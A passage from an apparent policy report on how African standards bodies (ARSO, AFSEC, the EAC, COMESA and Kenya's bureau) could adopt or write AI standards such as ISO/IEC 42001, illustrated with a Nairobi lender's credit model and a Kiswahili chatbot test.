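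| Applicants learn to game the score | Watch for sudden shifts in scores; limit repeat applications | Event logs |
| The supplier leaks borrowers' data | Investigate the supplier; send only the data the model needs | Supplier assessment, contract |

Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) lists the other documents an organisation typically keeps: the policy, the scope, the risk assessment and treatment plan, the statement of applicability, evidence of staff competence, internal audit reports and the results of management reviews. A small lender could keep all of these in a shared folder, and most of the cost is staff time.

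Under ETSI's standard, the lender would be a "system operator", and also a developer if it adapted the model. As an operator, it must investigate its supplier, repeat evaluations on the released model it intends to use, test the system before launch with the developer's support, and log what the system and its users do. If the supplier documents the model poorly, the lender must justify its choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier exists.

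Getting information from a supplier may be harder than justifying the choice. A large foreign supplier has little reason to answer a detailed questionnaire from one small customer in Nairobi. It would have more reason if every lender in East Africa asked for the same documents under the same standard. This benefit of regional adoption has little to do with customs or certificates.

To test the model, the lender runs it on the original applications for 1,000 loans that salaried borrowers repaid and 1,000 that traders repaid. The model would have refused 100 of the salaried borrowers and 300 of the traders. Because all of these borrowers repaid, the wrongful refusal rates are 10% and 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

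The lender itself sets the limit that decides whether the model passes. If its risk criteria allowed a maximum gap of 10 points, the lender would have to reject the model, negotiate changes or add enough human review to narrow the gap. If they allowed 25 points, it could launch the model. The lender could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with either limit, as long as it followed its process, kept the records and obeyed the law. An auditor would object if the lender set a limit of 10 points and then ignored it.

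The lender also learns least from this test about the applicants it turned away in the past, because it has no repayment records for them.

### Pass marks, languages and agents

SC 42 deliberately left the lender free to set its own limit, because it wrote one standard for credit models, crop-disease apps and cancer-screening tools, and no single pass mark could suit them all. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and notes that no ISO standard is a substitute for complying with local law. Someone else has to set the pass mark for the lender, perhaps a financial regulator, a group of banks or a committee writing a standard for credit models. Until one of them does, ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not show customers that the lender's model treats people fairly.

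Language is a similar case. Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers borrowers in Kiswahili. The standard's notes give culture, traditions, values and norms as examples of what an organisation may need to consider, so a careful lender would ask how well the chatbot works in Kiswahili. But the standard contains no Kiswahili test questions, no minimum score and no rule on how many native speakers should judge the answers. A careless lender could rely on the supplier's English results and hope the auditor did not ask about Kiswahili. The joint government trial suggests that English results would be a poor guide.

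Segun and colleagues propose test suites for more than 25 African languages, mainly for an early-warning system against deepfakes and disinformation. That use differs considerably from testing a lender's chatbot, but the same language data and annotators could serve both. A standards committee could then cite a named test instead of creating one. Someone would have to keep part of each test secret, or developers could train their models on the questions.

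ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to apply to agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, often by operating other software. The lender might let an agent contact late payers, negotiate new repayment schedules and update their accounts. The standard has no separate rules for agents, so the lender would apply its general clauses on risk, impact and monitoring.

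ETSI's requirements help more. The lender must give the agent only the permissions it needs in other systems, log its actions, and plan for incidents and recovery. The lender should also be able to restore a "known good state". These provisions would keep a collections agent out of the payroll system, but they do not specify whether it may threaten a borrower with court, how large a debt it may write off, or when it must stop and ask a person.

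An agent's mistakes can also build up over many steps, each of which looks reasonable. It might misread a message on Monday, change a repayment date on Tuesday, and report the borrower to a credit bureau on Friday for missing the new date. A test that grades one answer at a time would probably not catch this.

### What the 2025 paper on African AI safety measured

Whether African institutions could fill these gaps depends partly on how much they are already doing about AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

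Segun and colleagues used data from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 19 topics in 138 countries from November 2021 to November 2023. Five of the index's seven listed authors also worked on the paper. On the topic of safety, accuracy and reliability, the index records three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions, and the work of non-state actors such as universities and charities. Of 41 African countries, 11 (26.8%) had evidence of at least one kind, and Kenya was the only one with all three. Africa's average score was the lowest of any region.

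A country needed little to count as active. The evidence for Kenya includes a digital masterplan that calls for a future AI plan, and the evidence for Ghana includes the fact that its government was working on a policy framework. A country could also count because of a university's work while its government did nothing, although the word "states" in the abstract suggests government activity. The 26.8% figure therefore looks too high.

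However, the figure is best treated as a starting point, because it is three years old and the index left out about a quarter of the AU's members. The data predate the AU's adoption of its strategy and South Africa's publication of a draft policy framework in 2024.

Segun and colleagues also define AI safety more broadly than they measure it. Their definition covers serious threats to people and the environment, and they discuss election deepfakes, job losses and electronic waste under that heading. The index topic they use as a measure is much closer to whether systems work reliably, so a country with good rules on deepfakes and waste could still have a blank entry.

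Later work partly supports the paper. Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) draws on speeches, press releases, public statements and national strategies to argue that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to safety. This evidence is newer and of a different kind, so it adds some support to the paper's findings. Yilma and Wodajo see policymakers paying more attention to AI's risks, but also find that few countries had followed their strategies with legislation.

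The paper proposes five measures: policy grounded in human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, the early-warning system with its language tests, and an annual AU forum on AI safety and security. It mentions standards briefly, as something the forum would help to harmonise. The institute would probably matter more to a standards committee, because it would test locally developed models and could find out which tests work.

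Computing power would be a constraint. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of the most advanced models. ISO/IEC 42001 fits these conditions fairly well because a company can keep a risk register on a laptop, but the tests that would supply the register's content need more computing power.

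### The case against copying Europe

In June 2026 two scholars of technology law, Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, argued that African states should stop modelling their AI laws on the European Union's. Their article, published in Stuff as *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), also appeared elsewhere. They object that drafters in Kenya and Ethiopia have adopted the EU law's basic design, which bans some AI systems as unacceptable risks and places requirements on others, without first asking what AI is doing in those countries. They accept that Africa needs AI legislation and do not consider the European approach wrong in itself.

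Yilma and Mutung'u give two reasons. The first is weak enforcement. Many African countries have data protection laws but no functioning regulator, or one without enough money, and an AI law could have the same problem. The second is poor fit, because European law assumes mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. African states also borrowed their early data protection and cybercrime laws from Europe, and Yilma and Mutung'u suggest this is "perhaps" why data protection works poorly.

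The article suggests only tentatively that enforcement is weak because the laws were borrowed. A regulator with four staff would struggle to enforce any data protection law, wherever the idea came from. Separating the two explanations would require comparing borrowed and home-grown laws with similar budgets, which the article does not do. Its point about enforcement holds whichever explanation is right.

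Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to first find out how companies and public services use AI, who controls the data and who bears the harm. They want policymakers to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until there is a more carefully thought-out approach. They note that Ethiopia and Rwanda have already used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer.

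The moratorium is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a state that cannot enforce a data protection law would also struggle to keep AI out of private clinics. It could stop its own hospitals from buying AI, but some patients might then lose a screening test with nothing to replace it. A narrower rule might be safer, such as barring public hospitals from using a screening tool until someone has tested it on local patients.

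Nobody appears to have published a direct reply by 5 December 2026, but Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* takes a different approach, treating data governance as a route to regulating AI. It cites the EU, where data protection law laid a foundation for the AI Act, and recommends that African countries extend their existing rules to cover data quality, transparency and the protection of data workers. Many have laws they could extend, since Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Yilma and Mutung'u could fairly answer that governments already fail to enforce these laws.

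Their argument about laws is weaker when applied to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Davies describes as neutral between jurisdictions. The standard bans nothing, and a customer can demand it in a contract without waiting for a regulator, so weak enforcement is less of an obstacle. The argument applies more strongly to ETSI's standard, which European bodies approved partly with the AI Act in mind, and to any African law that makes a European standard compulsory.

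### Adopt, adapt or write

The quickest option for a standards body is to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, as Standards Australia did in February 2024, two months after the standard was published. Multinational suppliers already know the text, and a Kenyan software firm could show buyers in Sydney or Frankfurt a certificate they recognise. A small standards body also avoids using scarce expert time on clauses about management reviews, which need little, if any, adaptation for Africa.

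The drawback is that a body that adopts an international standard also adopts its gaps. A body that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 and calls it an AI safety standard gives lenders a procedure to follow, but leaves each lender to decide how many creditworthy applicants it may turn away.

Supporters of adaptation want to start from the international texts and fit them to local risks. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University calls for "Africa-centric AI standards rooted in universal principles" and says the South African Bureau of Standards shares this view. For the lender, an adapted standard might require testing the AI system on people with irregular incomes and checking its answers in the languages customers speak.

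Each national change to an international standard makes it less equivalent to the original. If Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt each alter different clauses, a firm may need three audits. Extra requirements cause less trouble than deletions, because a firm that meets the stricter version also meets the original.

Others want Africans to write the rules themselves. TechCabal's *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* asks whether the rules that will govern AI on the continent are "written for us, or about us". The argument draws on history, but it is also practical, because whoever drafts the rules first decides which harms they cover. A committee in Accra, for example, would be unlikely to overlook traders with irregular incomes.

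The main objection to an African committee writing its own standard is the time it would take. SC 27 started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and published it in October 2026, with the help of specialists from many countries. An African committee that began in 2027 and worked at the same pace would finish in 2031, after the AU strategy's target year of 2030, and the AI systems on sale by then could differ greatly from those on sale when it started. Until then, lenders would keep buying foreign models with no common standard. ETSI moved faster, going from a first specification in April 2025 to a full European standard that December, but it had British government documents to build on.

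A region can combine international standards with its own. It could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, so that foreign buyers recognise the certificates, and write short standards for what the international texts leave open. One might specify how to test a lending model on informal incomes, and another how to test a chatbot in Kiswahili or Hausa. A law, a contract or a lender's own risk criteria could then refer to these standards by number. Writing a test for Kiswahili chatbots would take native speakers, a few hundred prompts and a debate about what counts as a failure, but this would be much less work than writing an African ISO/IEC 42001 from scratch.

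## How a standard becomes an African standard

ISO/IEC 42001, or a new safety test for Kiswahili chatbots, would become an African Standard only once a continental body, most likely ARSO, approved it. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that ARSO had an AI committee, an AI project or a published AI standard. But its committees already use a procedure for food, car and textile standards, and a draft AI standard could go through the same steps.

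### Members, council and committees

ARSO started in 1977 with 21 governments, according to its *Activities of the African Organisation for Standardisation* (2017). By the time it wrote its strategic framework for 2012–2017, it had more than 30 members. In 2014, African heads of state called on every country to join. According to The Standard's *How delayed standards harmonisation threatens Africa's trade ambitions*, ten of Africa's 54 countries had still not joined in August 2026, which implies that ARSO had 44 members.

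ARSO's members meet in a General Assembly. A Council oversees the organization's activities and reports to the assembly. Uganda holds a Council seat from July 2025 to June 2028, according to UBC's *Africa Endorses Uganda for ISO Council*.

The Standards Management Committee probably matters most to anyone who wants an African AI standard. The Council approved its creation in November 2019, and The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Nigeria joins continental committee to harmonise standards* reports that 13 countries competed for seats. Nigeria came first with 27 votes, and Kenya, Burkina Faso, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia also won places. Regional economic communities take three-year turns running the committee's secretariat. The committee sets up and dissolves technical committees, appoints their chairs, approves their work programmes and recommends final drafts to the Council. A proposal for an AI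 committee would therefore go to a small group of standards officials, without needing a vote by AU ministers.

The technical committees do the detailed work. In July 2020 ARSO listed 80 of them by sector, including 22 for agriculture and food, 11 for chemistry and six for services. The list had no separate sector for AI.

### The five stages

ARSO turns proposals into standards under the rules of the African Standards Harmonisation Model (ASHAM). These rules are close to the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO and IEC committees follow, and ARSO (2022) scheduled a training session for its committee chairs on how the two fit together. AFSEC, the continental body for electrical standards, has introduced ASHAM into its own work, and its *Procedures for the work of technical committees* (2024) describes the harmonisation process as "almost the same" in both bodies. The deadlines and votes in the table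 are AFSEC's, and ARSO's may differ in places.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What a draft needs to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a subject or an existing text | 3 months, or up to 5 for a complex topic | Two-thirds of votes in favour and no more than two against |
| Preparation | A working group from at least four members writes a draft | Normally up to 18 months | The project leader considers it ready |
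| Committee | Committee members comment and settle differences | 4 months | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if consensus is in doubt |
| Enquiry | The committee votes on the draft | 3 months | Two-thirds in favour and no more than two against |
| Approval | All full members of AFSEC vote | 3 months | Two-thirds in favour and no more than 25% against |

(AFSEC's website gives shorter periods for the last two stages, including six weeks for approval, although the same entry also mentions a three-month vote. The 2024 procedure is probably the safer guide.)

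At most nine countries can vote in an AFSEC technical committee, with one vote each. If all nine vote, three objections are enough to stop a draft. At the enquiry stage, a country that votes against a draft has to give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. A country cannot vote in favour on condition that the committee changes the text.

These rules suit electrical plugs, because engineers can usually explain their objections to a plug in technical terms. The rules would be harder to apply to a chatbot test. If three countries objected that the test treated ordinary religious advice as harmful, they might see this as a defect in the test, while the other six saw it as a disagreement about values. The committee's secretary and chair, who prepare the report on the vote, would have to decide whether the objections counted.

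In the final vote, the limit on objections seems to matter more than the two-thirds majority. AFSEC does not count abstentions, so a draft with no more than a quarter of votes against it has at least three-quarters in favour. If all 44 ARSO members voted under this rule, it would take 12 votes against a standard to block it.

A member can also appeal if it thinks a committee broke the procedure or treated it unfairly. AFSEC does not hold the final vote until the appeal is resolved. This could take a while, because an appeal that reaches AFSEC's council needs a three-quarters majority.

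Outsiders can sometimes see drafts before the final vote. ARSO's 2022 training course covered notifying the World Trade Organization about draft African Standards, which lets foreign governments and exporters learn of them. National bodies also sometimes post drafts on their websites, as the Rwanda Standards Board has done with ARSO's *DARS 1651-3:2025* (2025), from the technical committee on financial services.

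### Adopting a text or writing one

AFSEC expects most of its committees' work to be adopting existing IEC standards. A proposal to adopt one unchanged can skip the preparation and committee stages and start at the enquiry stage. ARSO also adopts international texts. Engineering News reported that ARSO's car industry committee met for four days in South Africa to reach consensus on adopting some of them.

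A proposal to change an IEC standard to suit African conditions starts one stage earlier, at the committee stage, and the proposer has to give technical reasons for the changes. Standards from other organisations can also start there, and AFSEC gives European electrical standards as an example.

A committee may write a new standard if it finds a need that no suitable standard meets and knows of none being developed. A standard test for Kiswahili chatbots would probably qualify, unless SC 42 or another committee had already started something similar. The working group could hire a consultant if AFSEC's management committee agreed and someone was willing to pay for it.

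AFSEC also has a fast route for standards that a regional economic community has already approved. If the community used an equivalent consensus process, the management committee can send the standard straight to the final vote of all members, so the same countries don't have to debate the same text twice.

### Textiles in Kigali

ARSO's technical committee on textiles, TC 53, met in Kigali from 3 to 6 March 2026. Representatives of 15 countries agreed on 26 standards for textiles, leather and related products, according to News Ghana's *Africa Moves to Unify Textile Standards in Kigali Meeting* (2026).

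With eight-hour days, that leaves a little over an hour for each standard. Nobody could write and debate 26 technical documents at that pace, so the committee must have started from existing texts or had much of the work done beforehand. AFSEC's procedure is similar in that members normally build consensus by correspondence and on a shared website, and the chair arranges a meeting where necessary.

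A technical committee cannot publish a standard on its own. It proposes a final draft, which the Standards Management Committee recommends to the Council for approval. The agreement in Kigali therefore did not by itself make the 26 documents "new continental standards", as News Ghana calls them. It is good evidence that ARSO's committees can finish drafts, but weaker evidence about how long the whole procedure takes.

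Fifteen countries attended the meeting, more than the nine that may vote in an AFSEC committee. ARSO may allow larger committees, or some of the 15 may have been observers. About two-thirds of ARSO's members were absent, and their national standards bodies would later have to decide whether to adopt standards they had not helped to finish.

An AI committee would have trouble developing new tests at this pace. Textile experts can use established methods for measuring strength or shrinkage, but AI safety experts would first have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer in each language. The committee could move faster if it only had to approve ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged.

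### AFSEC and the texts it shares with ARSO

AFSEC adopts IEC standards for Africa, while ARSO covers most other subjects. The division is not strict, because ARSO's 2020 list of committees included seven for electrotechnology. AFSEC has its own council, management committee and technical committees, with a secretariat in Cairo, and it signed a regional adoption agreement with the IEC in November 2022.

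ISO/IEC 42001 could fall to either ARSO or AFSEC, because ISO and the IEC published it together. AFSEC has set up an advisory group under ASHAM for cases like this. The group identifies work that ARSO and AFSEC should do jointly, advises on adopting standards that interest both, and assigns the work to technical committees. The two bodies can also form a joint committee.

ARSO and AFSEC have also tried to combine their procedures. In July 2022, AFSEC's general assembly in Accra agreed to try ARSO's documents for three years and then review ASHAM as a single guide for both organisations. If they finish combining their procedures, it will matter less which of them receives an AI proposal first.

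### What ARSO has done about AI

As of 6 December 2026, ARSO did not appear to have announced any work on an AI standard. Its catalogue, work programme or 2022–2027 strategic plan might still contain an unpublicised entry on AI, and committees can spend months on a draft before outsiders hear of it. But the launch of an AI committee would probably have attracted some attention, because many African ministers have made speeches about AI since 2024.

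Published accounts of ARSO's General Assembly, held in Mombasa from 24 to 27 August 2026, mention no decision on AI or other digital matters, though the meeting would have been a good occasion to announce an African AI standard. More than 400 people attended, according to Kenya News Agency's *ARSO appoints public service head to push for Africa’s agenda* (2026). ARSO launched the Africa Quality Mark, a label for certified products, and appointed the head of Kenya's public service as a goodwill ambassador. Kenya's deputy president promised land in Nairobi for ARSO's headquarters.

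The priorities discussed in Mombasa help explain this. Kenya News Agency's *Assembly calls for harmonised standards to boost intra-African trade* (2026) lists them as agriculture, pharmaceuticals, textiles, cars, mining and tourism. A Kenyan government account, *African Countries Step Closer to Harmonising Standards to Boost Intra-African Trade*, also focuses on products, certificates and small manufacturers.

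ARSO also measures its progress in a way that gives it little reason to work on AI. Its secretary-general, Hermogene Nsengimana, told delegates that it had covered 28% of the tariff lines (customs categories for types of product) that countries had submitted under the AfCFTA. A new standard for shoes might raise that percentage, but a standard for a chatbot used over the internet would not, because the chatbot doesn't pass through customs.

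But ARSO also works on services. Its financial services committee, TC 73, could plausibly take up a test for credit-scoring models, including the one the lender in Nairobi wants to buy. The committee would need AI expertise, but its members would already know how banks use credit scores. The agreement ARSO signed with ISO in Kigali in October 2025 could also bring AI into ARSO's work programme, because ISO says it encourages the two organisations to align their programmes.

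### An illustration with ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose the Kenya Bureau of Standards asked ARSO in January 2027 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. (It has made no such request that is publicly known.) If ARSO followed AFSEC's rules, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Kenya submits a proposal that explains why African countries need a common standard for managing AI.
2. ARSO and AFSEC agree on who will handle it. The Standards Management Committee then gives it to an existing technical committee or sets up a new one.
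3. The secretariat obtains permission from ISO and the IEC to share the text with members.
4. The committee votes on the proposal and the text together, over three months. Its secretary has up to two months to report the result and respond to comments, and members have another two months to dispute the responses.
5. All members vote on the final draft, again over three months.
6. The Standards Management Committee recommends the draft, and the Council approves it.
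7. National standards bodies adopt the African Standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

The two votes would take six months, and the reports and disputes could add four more. If ARSO found an existing committee immediately, members would finish voting between the end of June and the end of October 2027. Setting up a new committee would take longer.

The document would hardly change. AFSEC keeps the international number of an adopted standard and puts its own prefix in front, and a country can then add another. The reference for an IEC standard that Egypt adopted through AFSEC would start with "EG AFSEC IEC", so a buyer abroad could still recognise the original. AFSEC also adds a notice stating whether it modified the text, and lists any changes in a table.

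The table compares this with other ways of producing an African AI standard. The times shown are the sum of AFSEC's normal limits for drafting, comments and votes, and exclude time spent on reports, disputes and Council approval.

| Route | Possible AI example | First stage | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a bloc's standard | An AI management standard that the East African Community had already approved | Approval | 3 months |
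| Adopt an international text unchanged | ISO/IEC 42001 | Enquiry | 6 months |
| Adapt an international text | ISO/IEC 42001 with a rule on testing for irregular incomes | Committee | 10 months |
| Write a new text | A safety test for Kiswahili chatbots | Proposal | 31 months |

If work on a Kiswahili test started in January 2027 and every stage took its full time, the final vote would end in July 2029. Reports and disputes could delay this to the end of 2029, very close to the AU strategy's target year of 2030, and countries would then need time to adopt the test. This schedule may be optimistic, because it allows 18 months for drafting, less than half the time SC 27 took to write and publish its guidance on attacks against AI systems.

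The three months for a bloc's standard are a little misleading too, since the bloc would first have spent time on its own procedure. But that route has an advantage for AI, because a few countries with the expertise could start without waiting for 44 members, and the rest could vote on a text that others had already used.

Keeping an African AI standard up to date would be another problem. AFSEC normally reviews its standards at least every five years, and it times the review of an adopted international standard to follow the international review. Between reviews, ISO and the IEC may amend the original. Under one clause of AFSEC's procedure, amendments are adopted automatically unless a member objects on technical grounds, but a later clause requires a vote of all members on each amendment. This contradiction may seldom cause trouble for cable standards, but if an amendment to an AI standard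 dealt with a new kind of attack, African firms would be left following the old text during a three-month vote.

### After publication

An African Standard has little effect on a company until national bodies adopt it. Under AFSEC's seemingly strict rules, members are "bound" to adopt an AFSEC standard within 12 months and must withdraw conflicting national standards within six. A country that took the full time for both steps would therefore have no standard on the subject for six months.

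The obligation is weaker in practice because the same procedure lets each member decide how to implement a standard in its national system and sets no penalty for missing the deadline. ARSO's officials have also complained about slow adoption. Beja (2026) reports in *Countries shift focus on standardisation to drive intra-African trade* that Nsengimana stressed in Mombasa that harmonisation alone was not enough. Nathan Sing'ambwa, who runs Zambia's standards body, told delegates that countries had to apply the standards as well as adopt them.

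Nobody appears to have published a count of how many African Standards each country has adopted. The available figures mostly describe how many ARSO has produced:

- ARSO had more than 2,100 standards in 2025, according to ECOS's *Celebrating the 2025 African Day of Standardisation* (2025), and more than 2,700 by August 2026.
- In March 2026 Nsengimana estimated that about 25% of the standards needed for products traded within Africa existed. He wanted to close most of the gap in four or five years.
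- News Ghana gives a narrower total of 1,044 standards "validated" under the AfCFTA before the textiles meeting.

The 25% and the 28% of tariff lines that Nsengimana reported in August probably do not show progress of three percentage points in five months, because they measure different things. Neither figure measures whether shops have sold any goods that meet an African Standard.

There is less evidence about use, and it is less encouraging. The Standard reports that "only a handful of countries" have accepted the principle that one test should be enough, and that ARSO has launched its quality mark in nine countries, with ten more to follow. Nine is about a fifth of ARSO's members, but whether a country has launched the mark does not show how many standards it has adopted. In a small example of take-up, 32 small and medium-sized firms in Rwanda received ARSO certificates for 72 food and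 agricultural products in March 2026. The Rwanda Standards Board (RSB) says the certification is aligned with African Standards that the board had adopted.

Several things could explain the delay. Countries outside ARSO use other standards, as Nsengimana pointed out, and members may lack laboratories that can test against the new ones. National bodies, which also inspect factories and certify products, have to find staff to review more than 2,700 standards.

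AFSEC keeps a database in which administrators can record whether each country has adopted an electrical standard, and its periodic reviews are supposed to assess how far countries and industries use the standard. If ARSO published the same information for all its standards, a company could see where an African AI certificate would be useful before paying for one.

Slow take-up would matter less for ISO/IEC 42001 than for a new African test. A national body that belongs to ISO can adopt international texts without ARSO, and South Africa was already asking for comments on a draft national standard for AI terminology in December 2025 (Government Gazette, 2025). If every African country adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, their standards would be harmonised even without an ARSO vote. The Kiswahili test has no international version, so Kenya and Tanzania could end up with different tests for the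 same chatbot unless ARSO or a regional bloc wrote a shared one.

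## How sub-regional blocs and national bodies adopt AI standards

A shared Kiswahili chatbot test would probably have its best chance of adoption in the East African Community (EAC), whose eight member states include Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Under the bloc's 2006 standardisation act, once the EAC's council of ministers declares an East African Standard, each state has six months to adopt it as a national standard without changing the text. Each state must also withdraw any national standard of similar scope and purpose. AFSEC, by comparison, gives its members a year and lets each decide how to carry out the obligation.

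### How Kenya applies the East African rule

Kenya's National Standards Council makes a text a Kenya Standard by declaring it in the official Kenya Gazette. *Gazette Notice No. 15384* (2025) includes four East African Standards among the new ones, for yoghurt, fermented milk, flavoured milk and lactose-free milk. It also withdraws Kenya's own standards for flavoured and lactose-free milk. The new flavoured milk standard, KS EAS 1191:2025, keeps its East African number after the Kenyan prefix, KS.

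Kenya seems to meet the six-month deadline for some products and miss it for others. At least 14 East African Standards became Kenya Standards on 16 July 2024, through the Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 8879* (2024). Eleven of them, all for bee products, nuts or animal feed, carry the year 2024, so Kenya probably adopted them roughly on time. The standards for plastic buckets and basins carry the year 2023, and the one for school chalk carries 2022. If the bloc declared the chalk standard in 2022, Kenya adopted it more than a year late.

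National bodies can also be slow to withdraw old standards. Kenya kept its own 2017 standard for certain canned vegetables until October 2025, although the East African standard that replaced it dates from 2023. The October notice does not list the East African standard among its new standards, so Kenya had presumably adopted it earlier, and canners may have had two standards to choose from until the withdrawal. Such an overlap could do more harm with AI. If two standards for credit models were in force, a lender could get a certificate against the weaker one and advertise it.

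The duty to withdraw also gives Kenya a reason to act early. If the EAC declared a code of practice for AI, Kenya would have to withdraw any code of its own with a similar scope. It could avoid this by persuading its neighbours to base the EAC code on the Kenyan text.

As far as is publicly known, by 6 December 2026 the EAC had not begun any of this for AI or announced an AI standard. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a draft AI strategy for the bloc was before ministers in November 2026. A strategy is not an East African Standard, so the six-month rule would not apply to it.

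### The 44% figure

Supporters of regional standards can cite East Africa, where conformity-assessment times fell by 44% between 2017 and 2023 and median compliance costs fell by more than half, according to African Business's *Harmonized Standards Could Unlock Seamless African Trade* (2026).

The figure appears in a one-paragraph item on the website Africa.com, which condenses an August 2026 article from the magazine African Business. The item does not name a study or specify which countries and products the figure covers. It also doesn't explain whether "time" means days in the laboratory or the whole wait for a certificate. Until somebody identifies the original data, the figure is too weak to support much of an argument.

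Even if the fall in waiting time is real, shared standards may not have caused all of it. New laboratory equipment, online applications or extra staff would also shorten the wait. A useful study would compare products that gained an East African Standard after 2017 with similar products that did not.

AI testing probably would not speed up in the same way. A laboratory can run a few hundred prompts through a chatbot in an afternoon, but finding Kiswahili speakers to judge the answers, and getting them to agree, would probably take longer. A shared standard would still save money if Tanzania accepted the judgements that Kenya had already paid for.

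### COMESA's AI framework

COMESA, which has 21 member states, is working on AI policy more visibly than the EAC. It had started consulting its members by June 2026, when Ngotho (2026) reported on a meeting in Nairobi about harmonised policies for AI and digital inclusion. *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the consultations began in Kenya and Zambia. COMESA also held four-day consultations in Kigali, which ITWeb Africa's *COMESA maps regional AI strategy* describes, and in Lilongwe in August.

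COMESA is preparing the documents itself, with comments from governments, companies, universities, donors and civil society. Its statement on the Lilongwe meeting lists the intended results as regional strategies on AI and digital inclusion, an action plan, and model policies and regulatory frameworks. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya pushes for common AI rules across COMESA* reports that the Nairobi meeting also aimed to strengthen cybersecurity.

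The World Bank supports the work through its Inclusive Digitalisation in Eastern and Southern Africa (IDEA) programme. When COMESA launched the programme in April 2025, allAfrica put its total at $2.5 billion over eight years, with a $10 million grant for COMESA in the first phase. Most of the programme has little to do with AI governance. It aims, for instance, to extend internet access to 180 million people. COMESA's AI framework therefore probably receives much less than the full $10 million from that grant. Malawi's own digital project also supported the consultation there.

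It is less clear whether the framework will name any technical standards. Whitehead quotes COMESA's stated goal to "harmonise policies, standards and regulations", but the results listed in Lilongwe do not include standards. On its programme page, *Harnessing AI for Inclusive Digital Transformation*, COMESA likewise promises regional strategies and "model policy frameworks". No public account of the framework mentions ISO/IEC 42001 or any other numbered standard.

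In December 2026, COMESA's harmonised AI framework was still under discussion. Waitathu's *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* describes the framework's purpose as helping states to advance the safe, responsible and inclusive development and use of AI. The AU's strategy uses similar wording, and both give standards bodies little to work from.

COMESA could fill that gap without writing its own AI standard. Its founding treaty refers members to African regional standards for traded products, and to suitable international standards where no African one exists. ARSO has no known AI standard, so by the same logic COMESA could recommend ISO/IEC 42001 in a sentence. But the treaty's rule is for products, so ministers would have to decide whether to extend it to an online lending service.

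Overlapping membership also complicates adoption. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda belong to both COMESA and the EAC, and Tanzania belongs to the EAC and SADC. Kenya could end up with two regional AI strategies that define a high-risk system differently. If both strategies referred to the same international standard, a company would at least need to keep only one set of records.

### ECOWAS and SADC

Under ECOWAS's harmonisation procedure, ECOSHAM, regional technical committees agree on a draft, ministers approve it as an ECOWAS standard, and national bodies then adopt it. In SADC, the national standards bodies cooperate through SADCSTAN, which produces harmonised texts and leaves more of the implementation to each country. Both systems developed around goods such as food and building materials. It is unclear whether either bloc has assigned AI to a standards committee.

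Some West African countries have worked together outside ECOWAS. In July 2026, six francophone countries adopted a shared framework for governing AI, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*. The advocacy organisation Niyel led the initiative and announced it alongside a United Nations meeting on AI.

A framework like this can move faster than an ECOWAS standard because only six governments have to agree to it. But an advocacy organisation cannot add a text to a national catalogue of standards, so each country's standards body would still have to adopt one that a laboratory or certifier could use.

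### What Kenya has already adopted

Kenya has at least two international AI texts among its national standards. Both became Kenya Standards in the notice of July 2024:

- KS ISO/IEC 8183:2023 sets out a life cycle for the data that AI systems use.
- KS ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024 gives guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems.

Kenya apparently adopted both standards unchanged, since they kept their international numbers and titles. The lender in Nairobi could use the second to plan its tests of a credit model. Neither is an AI management standard, and the lender could not use either to get its model certified as safe.

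Kenya adopted the guidance on quality in the year it was published internationally, but it has been much slower with some African Standards. The Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 5300* (2024) lists at least 23 of them as new Kenya Standards in May 2024. The oldest, on standard sand, date from 1990, and a long series on compressed earth blocks dates from 1996. Kenya's October 2025 notice adds ten more African Standards, nearly all for fish, shrimps and textiles, and none more than two years old. An African AI standard could therefore become a Kenya Standard quickly, but only if Kenyan officials chose to adopt it.

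ISO/IEC 42001 may be a Kenya Standard, since the Kenya Bureau of Standards calls it "KS ISO/IEC 42001:2023" in its draft code for AI. But it is not among the new ICT standards of May 2024 or in the October 2025 notice. Kenya publishes several such notices a year, so it may have adopted the standard in another one. The drafters may also have added the "KS" prefix because they expected adoption.

Kenya's building standards offer a useful model for AI standards. Kenya uses European standards for structural design, and in October 2025 it declared four national annexes to them as separate documents. A national annex lets a country set local values, such as loads, without rewriting the main text. Kenya could likewise adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged and put its own rules in an annex, such as rules on testing with irregular incomes or in Kiswahili.

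The comparison is imperfect because the European building standards identify where each country makes its own choices. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves those choices to each organisation, so a Kenyan annex would add requirements that certifiers would have to audit separately.

### Kenya's code of practice for AI

The Kenya Bureau of Standards' Technical Committee 94, which covers AI, software engineering and IT services, drafted Kenya's most ambitious AI text, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (2024, draft number DKS 3007). The code offers recommendations to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services.

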